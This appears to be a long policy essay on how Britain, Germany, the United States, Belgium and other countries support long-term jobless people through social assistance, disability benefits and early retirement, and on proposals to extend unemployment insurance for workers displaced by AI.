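Social assistance tops up a household's income to a minimum, provided its savings are small enough. Britain's version, Universal Credit, began in 2013. Since April 2026 a single person aged 25 or over has received a basic amount of about £425 a month, plus help with rent. For someone without children or a health condition that limits work, the calculation is

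payment = basic amount + rent support − 55% of take-home pay − assumed income from savings.

Suppose the clerk has a part-time job, earns enough to pay tax, and is offered extra hours worth £100. She pays £20 in income tax and £8 in national insurance. Her take-home pay rises by £72, so her Universal Credit falls by £39.60, and she is left with £32.40. Her effective marginal tax rate, the share of extra earnings she loses to taxes and reduced benefits, is 67.6 per cent. Few high earners in Britain face a rate that high. Someone earning too little to pay tax loses 55 per cent.

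A government could withdraw the benefit more slowly, but it would then have to pay more people. At a withdrawal rate of 55 per cent, a £425 payment without rent support ends when take-home pay reaches £773 a month. At 30 per cent, it would end at £1,417.

Universal Credit suits recurring joblessness better than unemployment insurance does. It requires no qualifying period of work, and it adjusts each month to the pay that employers report to the tax authority. A worker whose 12-week job ends needs no minimum past earnings to claim, although the first payment usually takes about five weeks to arrive.

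The test is much harder on someone who had a reasonable salary. If the clerk has £20,000 in savings, including her redundancy pay, she gets nothing until she has spent £4,000 of it. At £16,000 she can claim, but officials assume that her savings above £6,000 earn £174 a month, an annual return of nearly 21 per cent. Deducting this leaves her about £251 of the basic amount. Parliament has not changed the £16,000 limit since 2006, although prices have risen by well over half.

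Her husband's job may rule her out even if they have no savings. The basic amount for a couple is about £667 a month, so if they have no children and pay no rent, they get nothing once he takes home more than about £1,210 a month. Almost any full-time job pays more than that. Their home's value does not count against them, but Universal Credit does not pay their mortgage. After three months they can borrow from the government to cover some of the interest.

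The argument for these rules is reasonable, since a household with £20,000 is not destitute and money spent on it is not available for someone who has nothing. But the rules make displaced workers spend savings that could have paid for a course or a move to another city. If jobs never return, the clerk ends up on the same benefit anyway, with less to retire on. A colleague who earned the same salary and spent all of it could have claimed from the start. Middle-income workers who discover this may question what they get for their taxes.

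### Germany, Britain and the United States

In Germany, this drop in income used to be smaller. Until the end of 2004, people whose unemployment insurance ran out could move to unemployment assistance, which paid 53 per cent of their former take-home pay, or 57 per cent if they had children. It was means-tested but had no fixed end. In January 2005 Gerhard Schröder's government merged it with ordinary social assistance in a reform known as Hartz IV. A single claimant in western Germany then got €345 a month plus rent. Someone who had taken home €2,000 a month and paid €350 in rent would get €695 under the new system, when they could have received €1,060 under the old one.

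German unemployment then fell from about 11 per cent to about 5 per cent before the pandemic. Economists still disagree over how much of this the benefit cut explains, and their estimates are too far apart for Hartz IV to be good evidence for either side. *Transitions in the German Labor Market* (Michael Krause and Harald Uhlig, 2012) puts the effect at 2.8 percentage points. *Estimating Incentive and Welfare Effects of Nonstationary Unemployment Benefits* (Andrey Launov and Klaus Wälde, 2013) puts it at less than 0.1 points and finds that three quarters of workers were worse off once the lost insurance is counted.

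In 2023 a later government renamed the benefit Bürgergeld ("citizen's money") and relaxed its rules. A single person could keep €40,000 in savings during the first year. The present coalition replaced Bürgergeld in 2026, and most of the new rules applied from July. It left the basic amount at €563 a month but ended the more generous first-year treatment of savings. Savings limits now depend on age, from €5,000 for people up to 30 to €20,000 for those over 50. A 45-year-old clerk with €30,000 in ordinary savings could have claimed Bürgergeld as soon as her insurance ended. Now she must first spend €17,500, which would take nearly a year at €1,500 a month.

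The United States has no equivalent cash benefit for a jobless adult without children, apart from small payments in some states and counties. Its main cash assistance programme is for families with children, and federal money generally supports a family for no more than five years. Most jobless adults without children have to rely on food aid (SNAP), worth at most about $300 a month for one person, and on Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes.

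| | Germany | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly support for a jobless single adult | €563 plus rent | about £425 plus help with rent | usually food aid only, up to about $300 |
| Savings | limit of €5,000 to €20,000, depending on age | payment falls above £6,000 and stops above £16,000 | federal limit of $3,000 for food aid, which many states waive |
| Time limit | none | none | three months of food aid in three years, unless working or exempt |

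A budget law that Congress passed in July 2025 widened the work requirements for both American programmes. For food aid, people subject to the rule must work, train or volunteer for at least 80 hours a month to receive more than three months' help in three years. Time spent looking for work on their own does not count towards the 80 hours. Congress raised the upper age for this rule from 54 to 64 and extended the rule to parents whose youngest child is 14 or older.

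People drawing unemployment insurance are exempt from the three-month limit on food aid, so a displaced clerk's three months begin at about the time her unemployment benefit ends. In a state that pays benefits for 26 weeks, she could lose food aid about nine months after her layoff.

The Medicaid requirement is also 80 hours a month. It applies to adults aged 19 to 64 in the 40 states that extended the programme to more low-income people. Parents of children aged 13 or younger are among those exempt. States have to enforce the requirement by 1 January 2027 unless federal officials allow a delay. Someone who loses Medicaid for not meeting it cannot get subsidised private insurance instead.

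### Asking people to look for jobs that are not there

Universal Credit claimants may have to spend up to 35 hours a week looking for work. If they refuse a job or miss an appointment without a good reason, officials can impose a sanction, which usually stops their basic amount. The longest sanctions last 26 weeks.

Sanctions can get people into work. *Punitive Sanctions and the Transition Rate from Welfare to Work* (Gerard van den Berg, Bas van der Klaauw and Jan van Ours, 2004) found that a sanction raised the rate at which people who started claiming welfare in Rotterdam in 1994 moved into jobs by about 140 per cent. *How Effective Are Unemployment Benefit Sanctions?* (Patrick Arni, Rafael Lalive and Jan van Ours, 2013) found that sanctioned people in Switzerland also left unemployment faster, but many of them left the labour force, and those who found work earned less afterwards.

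Later evidence is less favourable to benefit sanctions. The British government's study, *The Impact of Benefit Sanctions on Employment Outcomes* (2023), found that sanctioned Universal Credit claimants moved into paid work more slowly and earned less when they did. *The Impacts of Benefit Sanctions* (2022), a review of 94 studies by Serena Pattaro, Nick Bailey and colleagues, found that sanctions tended to raise employment in the short run but worsened job quality and increased hardship.

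Some people respond to job-search rules by moving to a benefit without them. *Can't Work or Won't Work* (2018), by Silvia Avram, Mike Brewer and Andrea Salvatori, examines British single parents who had to start looking for work when their youngest child reached a certain age. It reports that some found jobs, while others moved to disability benefits or left the benefit system.

American work requirements have mostly removed people from programmes. In *Employed in a SNAP?* (2023), Colin Gray, Adam Leive and colleagues compared Virginians on either side of the age limit for food aid's work requirement at the time. The requirement cut participation by 53 per cent and had no detectable effect on employment. Arkansas introduced a work requirement for Medicaid in 2018, and about 18,000 people lost coverage within months. In *Medicaid Work Requirements* (2019), Benjamin Sommers and colleagues found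 no rise in employment. More than 95 per cent of surveyed people in the target group already met the requirement or should have been exempt, and many were confused about how to report their hours.

None of these studies tested sanctions in an economy with a lasting shortage of jobs, and Dutch employment was growing during the Rotterdam study. Where there are few vacancies, officials cannot test claimants by offering them a job, as Beveridge proposed, and can only count their applications. Stricter rules then save money mainly when people fail to comply.

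Governments could relax the conditions when jobs are scarce, but the United States has made this harder. States used to be able to suspend the limit on food aid in areas with too few jobs, even if unemployment was well below 10 per cent. Outside Alaska and Hawaii, they can now do so only where local unemployment is above 10 per cent. Even after the 2008 financial crisis, the national rate barely reached that level. A state where software had pushed unemployment from 4 to 6 per cent would not qualify.

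In 2019 Germany's constitutional court ruled that sanctions cutting the basic amount by more than 30 per cent were generally unconstitutional, partly because the government could not show that larger cuts worked. The court did not rule out a complete cut when someone refuses a real and suitable job. This exception makes sense, because the refused offer shows that a job was available. The 2026 law uses the exception and also lets officials stop payments to people who repeatedly miss appointments.

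Some conditions are still worth keeping in a long transition, because they keep claimants in touch with the employment office and taxpayers may be more willing to support people who are visibly trying. An hour on a useful course serves both purposes better than an hour applying for a job that 200 other people want.

### Where Belgians went when benefits ended

Until 2026 Belgians could draw unemployment benefit indefinitely. In July 2025 parliament voted to end this, and new claimants now get 12 months of benefit, plus up to another year if they have worked long enough. Existing claimants who had been unemployed for more than 20 years lost their benefit first, on 1 January 2026. Those out of work for more than eight years followed in March.

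*La réforme du chômage du gouvernement Arizona est un échec* (Cambier, 2026) reports that 137,130 people have lost benefit since January, according to Belgium's national employment office, ONEM. Only 14.4 per cent of them found work straight away, while the government had expected 33 per cent. Between 37 and 49 per cent of these jobs were with temporary work agencies. Another 43.1 per cent of those who lost benefit now receive social assistance.

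These figures are official, although the union that publicised them opposes the reform. If nobody has both a job and social assistance, more than two fifths of those who lost benefit have neither. Some presumably live on a partner's income or have moved to another benefit, and local welfare offices rejected thousands of applications. Of the people whose situation ONEM could not establish, more than 76 per cent were still registered as jobseekers, although they no longer had to be, which suggests that most were still interested in work.

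Vivalis (2025), a regional health and welfare agency in Brussels, forecast what would happen to people who lost unemployment benefit, based on what had happened to those who lost it in 2015. This forecast can be compared with the regional employment agency's study of 15,500 people who lost benefit in the first quarter of 2026, which The Brussels Times reports in *Nearly half who lose unemployment benefits in Brussels* (2026).

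| Situation after losing benefit | Forecast | Result within three months |
|---|---|---|
| In work | 21% | 12.6% |
| On social assistance | 32% | almost half |
| On sickness or disability benefit | 5% | 8.9% |

The forecast covered everyone under 55 who had been on benefit for over two years, while the result covers only people who had been out of work for more than eight years. Worse outcomes were therefore likely. Nearly two thirds of the people in the Brussels study had little education, and 39 per cent were 50 or older. Even the 12.6 per cent figure overstates the results, because only 7.1 per cent had a contract lasting at least 28 days.

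By August more Belgians were receiving social assistance than unemployment benefit. Over a year, the number on social assistance had risen from 166,000 to more than 200,000, while the number on unemployment benefit had fallen from 304,000 to 185,500, according to The Brussels Times' *Number of Belgians receiving social assistance overtakes unemployment claimants for first time* (2026). The federal government had set aside €300 million to compensate welfare offices, which spent it in nine months. The government then added €210 million, according to The Brussels Times' *Belgian government allocates extra funds to social welfare after unemployment benefit reform* (2026). The total of €510 million is about a quarter of the nearly €2 billion the government had hoped to save on unemployment benefits. Municipalities have also borne some of the cost, and many have raised taxes.

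In September the Constitutional Court accepted a time limit in principle but rejected the transitional rules, which gave the shortest notice to people who had been on benefit longest. The court said everyone should have had 12 months' notice. The Brussels Times' *€225 million to be paid after unemployment transition rules cancelled* (2026) reports that 80,524 people may be due back payments. About half of them had been on social assistance in the meantime and will get only the difference.

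Results were very different in Luxembourg, where nearly two thirds of people find work within three months of their benefit ending, according to Aulner (2026) in *Aarbechtsmarché*. But Luxembourg normally pays benefit for a year, so most people who reach the limit had a job fairly recently, whereas many of the Belgians had not worked for well over a decade.

Belgium's first year is therefore weak evidence of how a two-year limit will affect a newly displaced clerk. The figures also lack a comparison group, so nobody can say how many of the 14.4 per cent who found work would have done so anyway. They are better evidence of what happens when a country with many long-term unemployed people stops their unemployment insurance. Most of them did not go to work. Many moved to a benefit that pays less, depends on household income and is partly funded from local budgets. Dulbea (2024), a group of economists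 in Brussels, had warned of this and said people were also likely to move to disability benefit.

### Disability benefit as a way out of unemployment

Rich countries have supported large numbers of permanently jobless people before, mostly without calling them unemployed. American Disability Insurance pays former workers who have a health condition that prevents substantial work and is expected to last at least a year or end in death. Officials also consider age, education and experience, so the definition of disability depends partly on a person's chance of finding other work. A 57-year-old builder with a damaged back and little schooling may qualify, while a 35-year-old accountant with the same back does not.

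David Autor and Mark Duggan, in *The Rise in the Disability Rolls and the Decline in Unemployment* (2003), studied why the share of working-age adults on disability benefit grew by 60 per cent between 1984 and 2001, although health was improving. Congress relaxed the medical screening in 1984. Demand for workers with little education also fell, and their wages fell behind the average. Because the benefit formula was tied to average wages, the benefit replaced a growing share of what these workers could earn.

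Autor and Duggan estimate that these changes doubled the rate at which displaced high-school dropouts left the labour force. People outside the labour force are not counted as unemployed, so this lowered the measured unemployment rate by half a percentage point. Some of America's apparent success in keeping unemployment down in the 1990s therefore came from how people without jobs were classified.

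The same pattern appeared in areas exposed to Chinese imports. In *The China Syndrome* (2013), Autor, Dorn and Hanson found that annual government payments there rose by about $58 per resident for each additional $1,000 of imports per worker. Medical benefits accounted for about $18 of this and disability benefits for about $8. Unemployment insurance added about $3.40, and Trade Adjustment Assistance only 23 cents.

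Most people who receive disability benefit have real conditions that would matter less if employers wanted them. To estimate how many could have worked, Nicole Maestas, Kathleen Mullen and Alexander Strand compared applicants assigned to stricter and more lenient examiners, much as Hyman did with trade petitions. In *Does Disability Insurance Receipt Discourage Work?* (2013), they found that about 23 per cent of applicants were borderline cases, whose result depended on the examiner. Two years after the decision, employment in this group was 28 percentage points lower than it would have been without the benefit. Even in this group, most would not have been working without the benefit.

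The Netherlands took this further than any other country. From 1967 its disability scheme paid up to 80 per cent of the last wage, potentially until pension age, and people could qualify after losing only 15 per cent of their earning capacity. Until 1987 officials could treat a partly disabled person as fully disabled if suitable work was hard to find. Employers and unions helped run the scheme, and both preferred it to layoffs. By 1990 it had nearly a million recipients in a country of 15 million.

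Dutch governments eventually reduced the number of people on disability benefit. They charged employers more if their staff went on the benefit, required two years of sick pay instead of one, and in 2006 raised the threshold for new claims to a 35 per cent loss of earning capacity. *The Rise and Fall of Disability Insurance Enrollment in the Netherlands* (Pierre Koning and Maarten Lindeboom, 2015) credits these reforms with a steep fall in new claims.

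Something similar happened in Britain's former coalfields. The number of people on incapacity benefits roughly trebled between the late 1970s and the mid-1990s, with the highest rates in areas that had lost mines and heavy industry. Universal Credit has kept some of the incentive to claim on health grounds. Its supplement for people too ill to work used to double a single person's basic amount, and those who received it did not have to look for a job. Parliament halved the supplement for most new claimants from April 2026.

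Office workers may find it harder than miners did to qualify for disability benefit. A bad back can end a miner's career but seldom stops someone from using a computer, and under the American rules the ability to do desk work usually counts against a claim. Mental illness is an exception because it can prevent desk work, and long unemployment can itself cause depression. A government that relied on disability benefit to support displaced clerks would in effect help them only if they became ill.

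### Retiring people early

When unemployment rose after the oil shock of 1973, many Western European governments encouraged older workers to leave the workforce. France already guaranteed workers laid off at 60 or over about 70 per cent of their former pay, and in 1977 it extended this to workers of that age who resigned. Belgium introduced a "bridge pension" in 1974, which combined unemployment benefit with a supplement from the former employer. German companies dismissed workers at 59, and these workers drew unemployment insurance for a year before qualifying for a pension at 60.

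Jonathan Gruber and David Wise describe the result in *Social Security and Retirement around the World* (1999). In the early 1960s more than 70 per cent of men aged 60 to 64 were in the labour force in nearly every country they studied. By the mid-1990s the share was below 20 per cent in Belgium, France, Italy and the Netherlands, and about 35 per cent in Germany. Unemployment was only one cause, since richer people also chose more leisure, but the pension rules often made working another year financially unattractive.

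Ministers hoped that employers would give the vacated jobs to young people. A later volume by Gruber, Wise and Kevin Milligan, *The Relationship to Youth Employment* (2010), found no evidence across 12 countries that early retirement had this effect. Employers often did not replace the people who left, and the contributions needed to pay the retirees made other workers more expensive to employ. If the amount of work really were limited, the ministers' argument would be stronger than it was in the 1980s.

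In Austria, longer unemployment benefits led more older workers to retire early or claim disability benefit. In *Extended Unemployment Benefits and Early Retirement* (2016), Lukas Inderbitzin, Stefan Staubli and Josef Zweimüller studied the regions where older workers could claim unemployment benefit for four years. Many workers over 50 stayed on it until they could move to disability benefit or a pension, and never went back to work.

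### Was this coping?

Several countries supported a tenth or more of their working-age population outside work for decades and remained rich and democratic. They paid many of these people far more than social assistance would have, without requiring pointless job applications. For a 59-year-old steelworker in a town with no steelworks, a pension was probably kinder than a retraining course, and perhaps cheaper. The Netherlands in 1990 is evidence against the claim that a welfare state cannot support large numbers of people permanently.

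But these schemes based lasting support on illness or age, so a healthy 40-year-old who lost a job in the same town got only temporary help. Applicants for disability benefits had to prove that they could not work, and trying a job could weaken their case. Americans on disability insurance can test their ability to work for nine months, but after that, those who earn more than about $1,690 a month can lose the whole payment. In a typical year, fewer than 1% of recipients leave the programme because they have returned to work. Many recipients also face suspicion from neighbours and the press that they are cheating.

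Moving unemployed people onto disability benefits or into early retirement can be partly reversed. In 1993 the Netherlands re-examined younger disability recipients under stricter rules. Lex Borghans, Anne Gielen and Erzo Luttmer found that for each euro of benefit people lost, they earned 62 cents more and drew 30 cents more from other programmes (*Social Support Substitution and the Earnings Rebound*, 2014). Some of them could therefore return to work, though the economy was creating jobs at the time. Early retirement has also declined. In Germany, the share of people aged 60 to 64 in work rose from about 20 per cent in 2000 to about 65 per cent in 2023.

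However, those German figures cover different generations. Governments reversed early retirement by keeping later generations at work, and hardly anyone who had left in 1985 came back. The number of disabled workers on the American programme fell from nearly nine million in 2014 to just over seven million in 2024, but mainly because fewer people joined and many recipients reached pension age. Restricting new entry works within a few years, but governments keep paying existing recipients until they retire.

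The cost of early retirement depends heavily on age, which limits how far it could be used for workers displaced by automation. Half pay from 57 to 65 costs four years of a worker's wages, compared with eighteen and a half years for half pay from 30 to 67. Early retirement was affordable partly because the people losing their jobs were miners and steelworkers in their fifties, whereas the clearest weakness in AI-exposed work so far is among people aged 22 to 25.

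## Proposals to extend unemployment insurance

The most detailed proposals from 2025 and 2026 for fixing unemployment insurance are American, partly because the American system has more flaws. The proposals differ on what triggers payments, who receives them, how long they last and who funds them.

### The Wyden bill

On 23 October 2026, Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the US Senate's finance committee, released a draft of the Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act. The Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026) describes minimum standards for state benefits, longer-lasting benefits in downturns, an allowance for jobseekers not covered by unemployment insurance, and "Transition Wages" for people who retrain after AI displaces them.

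Wyden's draft builds on a bill from the year before. That bill would require states to offer at least 26 weeks of regular benefits, and the federal government would pay for extra weeks when unemployment was high (Office of Senator Bennet, *Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act of 2025 Section-by-Section Summary*, 2025).

| Average unemployment rate over three months | Extra weeks | Total with 26 regular weeks |
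|---|---|---|
| 5.5% | 13 | 39 |
| 6.5% | 26 | 52 |
| 7.5% | 39 | 65 |
| 8.5% | 52 | 78 |

CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* reports that Wyden's version would double the duration of benefits to 52 weeks. Blake (2026), in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*, gives the same total for when unemployment is at 8.5 per cent. But the 2025 bill added 52 weeks to the regular 26. If Wyden has kept that rule, the maximum is 78 weeks, not 52.

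States would also get the first 13 weeks if the national rate rose half a point above its lowest three-month average of the past year, or if the insured rate reached 5 per cent. The 2025 bill drops the comparison with earlier years, which now ends the extension when high unemployment lasts. People already receiving the extra weeks could finish them even if the rate fell.

Under these rules, the bookkeepers in the earlier example, whose layoffs push a state's unemployment rate from 4 to 6 per cent, would get 13 more weeks of benefits. The present triggers would probably give them none. But the new triggers still don't count people who stop looking for work. A July 2026 paper on AI and the federal budget by Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner includes a scenario of permanent displacement in which unemployment rises by 2 percentage points and participation, the share of adults who are working or looking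 for work, falls by 4. If unemployment started at 4 per cent and participation at 62 per cent, the share of adults with a job would fall from 59.5 to 54.5 per cent, but the 6 per cent unemployment rate would add only 13 weeks. If the statistics still counted people who had given up looking as unemployed, the rate would be about 12 per cent and the bill would add 52 weeks.

The bill would make a bigger difference to people who lose jobs repeatedly. Under the 2025 rules, the weekly benefit is 75 per cent of average weekly earnings in the worker's best quarter, up to a state maximum of at least two thirds of the state's average wage. The worker who alternates 12 weeks at $1,000 with 8 weeks out of work would get between about $520 and $690 a week, depending on how her jobs fall within the quarter. With no unpaid waiting week, she would receive roughly $12,500 to $16,600 over three gaps, compared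 with $3,300 in Florida now. The graduate laid off in June after less than six months' work would also qualify, because states would have to count the latest completed quarter and accept total earnings of $1,500.

People without enough insured work could claim a jobseeker allowance of $250 a week for 26 weeks, or for longer when unemployment was high. It would cover freelancers and people who had never had a job, as long as they were looking for work. When unemployment was above 7.5 per cent, people with a record of self-employment could also claim a supplement that raised their total payment to about 75 per cent of their previous earnings.

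The federal government would pay for the allowance and all of the extra weeks, but states would still fund regular benefits by taxing employers. Few legislatures would keep lower standards, because their state's employers would then lose their credit against the federal unemployment tax, raising their bill from $42 to $420 a year for each worker.

To fund worker assistance, Wyden also proposes an excise tax on data centre operators and an end to several tax breaks for data centres. The excise tax would fall on hardware, where Growiec and colleagues expect the lasting profits to be, but operators could respond by building abroad.

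Transition Wages are the part aimed at automation. Blake reports up to 26 additional weeks of support during retraining, but also cites a report in the newspaper Roll Call that describes income support lasting up to two years. The additional 26 weeks would just allow the payroll clerk to finish a year-long course if she started it on the day she was laid off, while two years would give her time to look for work first.

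The longer duration is easier to defend than the higher weekly rate. A rate of 75 per cent is far above the 28 to 48 per cent that Cohen and Ganong's figures support, and Ganong and Noel found that extensions protect spending much better than higher weekly payments. A high rate also creates the problem that Ljungqvist and Sargent described. In a state with average wages, a clerk who had earned $1,000 a week would get $750, so she would lose money by taking a beginner's job at $700. Congress could avoid much of this by keeping the 78 weeks but paying less per week, or by lowering the benefit in the second year.

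Republicans controlled the Senate when Wyden released the draft, and Blake thought the draft had little chance of getting through the committee without their support.

### Other American plans

Robert Litan's *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* presents transition insurance as a new way to protect workers from the disruption that AI may cause, and estimates its cost. The cost of such insurance depends heavily on whether it pays people while they are out of work or only after they accept a worse job. Litan has proposed the second kind before. In *Insuring America's Workers in a New Era of Offshoring* (2005), he, Lael Brainard and Nicholas Warren suggested wage insurance for long-serving workers who lost their jobs for any economic reason. It would have covered half the drop in pay for up to two years, to a maximum of $10,000 a year. Because it would have paid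 nothing to people who stayed unemployed, they put the cost at only roughly $25 a year per worker, less than the $42 employers already pay in federal unemployment tax.

Marinescu proposes two tiers of support. The first, AI Adjustment Insurance, would give workers displaced by AI longer unemployment benefits, retraining and wage insurance. The second, a Digital Dividend, would be a small cash payment to everyone, funded by a tax on the digital sector. If unemployment turned out to be widespread and lasting, the government would raise the dividend until it became an income guarantee.

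This plan suits the uncertainty about AI better than the others because a government would not have to predict which scenario was coming, and the system for paying everyone would already exist if it were needed. But raising the dividend takes far more money than starting it. A payment of $100 a month to 270 million American adults would cost $324 billion a year, about 1 per cent of national output, and $1,000 a month would cost ten times as much. Someone also has to recognise when joblessness has become lasting, which British ministers failed to do for most of the 1920s. A framework that the AI company Anthropic published in June 2026 similarly groups policies into tiers, with higher tiers for greater measured disruption. Agreeing on the measurements in advance would make it harder for a government to keep calling a lasting problem temporary.

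*Solidarity Insurance for AI* (Hertel-Fernandez 2026) proposes letting workers who lose their jobs choose between the state's fund and one run by a union or another certified workers' organisation. The union or organisation would pay their benefits, help them find jobs and arrange retraining. Employers and workers would contribute, the federal government would add a subsidy, and the state would transfer enough money to the union funds to cover the benefits of everyone who chose them. These funds could charge for additional services.

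The strongest evidence for this idea is that, in the 2022 survey, unemployed Americans who had been covered by a union contract were more than twice as likely as others to have applied for benefits. A union fund would also have a reason to help people claim, since it would want to recruit them. Hertel-Fernandez openly describes recruitment as a second purpose of the plan, as American union membership has fallen from about a third of the workforce to a tenth. In a poll he cites, at least half of voters supported the plan after hearing arguments for and against it. Some employers and Republican legislators would presumably oppose it because it would help unions gain members.

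Union-linked unemployment funds can lose members if each fund has to bear its own risk, as happened in Sweden. In 2007 the government raised members' fees and tied them to unemployment within each fund, so people in the least secure occupations paid most. Anders Kjellberg's *The Decline in Swedish Union Density since 2007* (2011) describes how members then left the funds in large numbers. A fund for payroll clerks would face the same problem if software replaced them. Hertel-Fernandez's proposal avoids most of this problem by having the state cover the cost of benefits, but its optional extra charges could bring some of it back.

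Third Way, a centrist think tank, published a plan in May 2026 for a national minimum benefit, wider eligibility and federal wage insurance. The plan would lengthen benefits automatically "when layoffs spike". This trigger suits a recession, but layoffs have barely risen in the occupations most exposed to AI, where employers have mainly stopped hiring.

### Plans from Britain and Singapore

In *Pathways to Work*, a consultation paper of March 2025, the British government proposed replacing two contributory benefits with a new Unemployment Insurance of about £138 a week. The existing benefit for jobseekers paid about £90 a week for up to six months. As a contributory benefit, the new insurance would ignore savings and a partner's wages, which would help a clerk who cannot get Universal Credit because her husband works. But £138 would replace less than a fifth of a £750 weekly wage. The plan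 would also limit how long some people too ill to work could receive payments, when previously they could draw their contributory benefit indefinitely.

Singapore had no unemployment benefit of this kind until April 2025, when it began paying people who had lost their jobs involuntarily and had earned no more than S$5,000 a month. The payment is up to S$1,500 in the first month and falls to S$750 by the fourth, for a total of up to S$6,000 over six months. Claimants must look for work or train. The falling schedule is close to what Hopenhayn and Nicolini recommended and has the same weakness in a long transition, because it pays least when savings are likely to be lowest.

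Shira Greenberg Gelbwaser (2025), a former chief economist of Israel's finance ministry, looks beyond insurance to households' income from capital. She compares OECD countries and finds that those with low household savings, limited social protection and ageing populations would gain most from policies that build up such income. In some countries, the self-employed would be among the first groups to reach. Capital income is a sensible hedge for people with years to save, but people who lose their jobs soon will not have time to save enough.

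The plans compare as follows across the three scenarios. The first row uses the rules of the 2025 bill.

| Plan | Long transition | Recurring joblessness | Lasting job scarcity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wyden's bill | Up to 78 weeks, but only 26 if overall unemployment stays low and she does not retrain | Strong, because entry is easy and benefit follows the best quarter | Delays exhaustion; reaches new entrants for a limited time |
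| Litan's earlier wage insurance | Helps once she takes a worse-paid job | Weak, because short jobs do not qualify | Pays nothing to people without work |
| Marinescu's two tiers | Strong if officials accept that AI caused the layoff | Depends on proving the cause each time | Dividend can grow into an income guarantee |
| Hertel-Fernandez's union funds | Better advice and take-up, same time limit | Fund could support her across employers | Little effect unless the state pays for longer |
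| British Unemployment Insurance | Small payment, no means test, fixed limit | Requires recent contributions | Runs out |

### Eighteen months without work

An American payroll clerk who earned $1,000 a week and is out of work for 78 weeks loses $78,000 in wages. The share that unemployment insurance replaces depends on the program's rules and on how many other people are unemployed.

The example assumes that under the present rules her state pays half her wage for 26 weeks. At 8.5 per cent unemployment, Extended Benefits could add up to 20 weeks if the state had adopted the optional trigger and its unemployment had recently risen. The second plan uses Marinescu's design with invented amounts. Workers displaced by AI would get 52 extra weeks at the same half pay, and everyone would get a dividend of $100 a month.

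| Rules | Unemployment stays at 4.5% | Unemployment jumps to 8.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Present rules | $13,000 | up to $23,000 |
| The 2025 bill | $19,500 | $58,500 |
| Two tiers, AI accepted as the cause | $40,800 | $40,800 |
| Two tiers, AI not accepted as the cause | $14,800 | up to $24,800 |

She would now get $3,300 in Florida, where unemployment is low. If Wyden's limit is 52 weeks in all, the $58,500 falls to $39,000. If Transition Wages lasted 26 weeks at the same rate, they could raise the $19,500 to $39,000, but only if she retrained and officials agreed that technology had displaced her.

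The left-hand column is more worrying for automation, because job losses confined to a few occupations may never trigger the extra weeks of benefits, however long a laid-off worker searches.

None of these totals includes health insurance, which the economist Kathryn Anne Edwards (2026) considers the main obstacle to any American programme for long-term unemployment. Someone covered through an employer can usually keep the policy for 18 months after a layoff, but has to pay the employer's share too. At the average family premium of $26,993 in KFF's *Employer Health Benefits Survey* (2025), that comes to about $2,290 a month, more than the entire benefit of about $2,170 at half pay. Subsidised private insurance or Medicaid may be cheaper, but the clerk then has to deal with a second set of rules. Workers in Germany or Britain don't have this problem.

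### Should aid depend on AI being the cause?

Several plans would pay more to workers who lose their jobs to AI. AI Frontiers' *We Need a New Kind of Insurance for AI Job Loss* (2025) proposes a separate AI Displacement Insurance, arguing that workers cannot wait for their industry to recover if AI makes it obsolete. GovAI's *Addressing the U.S. Labor Market Impacts of Advanced AI* suggests exploring "automation adjustment assistance" that could expand as job losses increase. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* argues instead for supporting people who lose a job for any reason.

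Employers' statements are unreliable evidence of whether automation caused a layoff. Employers cited AI for about 55,000 of the 1.2 million American job cuts announced in 2025, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps companies with layoffs. In March of that year, New York State began asking companies that filed notice of a mass layoff whether automation was a reason. Bloomberg reported in early 2026 that none had said yes. Companies may like to tell investors that AI has made them efficient, but they have little to gain from telling a state government so.

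A benefit tied to AI would give employers new reasons to misstate why they laid people off. If taxpayers funded it, employers could get departing staff a better payment, at no cost to themselves, by blaming AI. An employer whose own taxes rose with each AI layoff would have a reason to blame weak sales instead.

Even an honest employer often could not say which workers AI had displaced. Suppose a bank that adopts AI cuts 200 clerks, when it would have cut 120 without it. AI caused 80 of the losses, but they cannot be traced to 80 particular clerks. Each clerk has a 40 per cent chance of having lost their job because of AI, so none would be paid if they had to show that AI was more likely than not the cause. If all 200 were paid, most of the money would go to people who would have lost their jobs anyway.

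Indirect job losses are even harder to attribute to AI. A bookkeeping firm that never used AI may close because its clients have switched to software, and a café may close because the office next door has emptied. A test based only on whether the employer had adopted AI would miss the staff of both.

Fairness is another concern. In the table, when unemployment is low, a clerk who worked for a bank that adopted AI receives $40,800, while a clerk with the same wage and the same 18-month search receives $14,800 because she worked for a shop that went bankrupt. The second clerk needs the money just as much and is looking for the same disappearing jobs.

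One argument for special treatment is that society gains from AI and owes something to the workers who lose their jobs to it. Another is that promising them help might make workers less likely to resist the technology. Both arguments have some merit. Congress created Trade Adjustment Assistance partly for the same reasons, but that programme reached few of the workers it was meant for.

The argument for compensation is mostly about who should pay, and a government can tax those who gain from automation without asking each claimant what caused her layoff. The Office of Senator Mark Kelly's *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share* (2026) describes a federal trust fund for workers, jobseekers and communities, paid for by the companies that gain most from AI. Revenue from Wyden's data centre tax could also support everyone who loses a job.

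If some workers need longer support, officials could identify them by occupation. A state could add weeks of benefits for everyone whose last occupation had lost, say, a tenth of its jobs nationally in two years. A bank clerk and a shop clerk would both qualify, even if overall unemployment were 4.5 per cent. The rule would still be unfair to someone whose occupation had shrunk by 9 per cent, and it would not cover new graduates. But officials could apply it within days using published statistics, whereas a trade petition required an investigation.

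### Is better insurance enough?

Phil Gramm, a former Republican senator, and Michael Solon of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, oppose expanding the safety net in response to AI. They argue that earlier programmes did little for people moving between jobs and raised costs for everyone else, and that expanding them could "idle millions of workers".

Acosta and colleagues' estimates allow a rough check of that number. Extending benefits from 26 to 78 weeks takes four 13-week steps. Three of them start below 60 weeks, where each step raised unemployment by 0.28 percentage points. Together, those three would add 0.84 points, or about 1.4 million people in an American labour force of 170 million. So the effect could exceed a million people in a slump severe enough to trigger all 78 weeks. But more than 14 million people would be unemployed by then, and about nine in ten of them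 would be out of work even without the extension.

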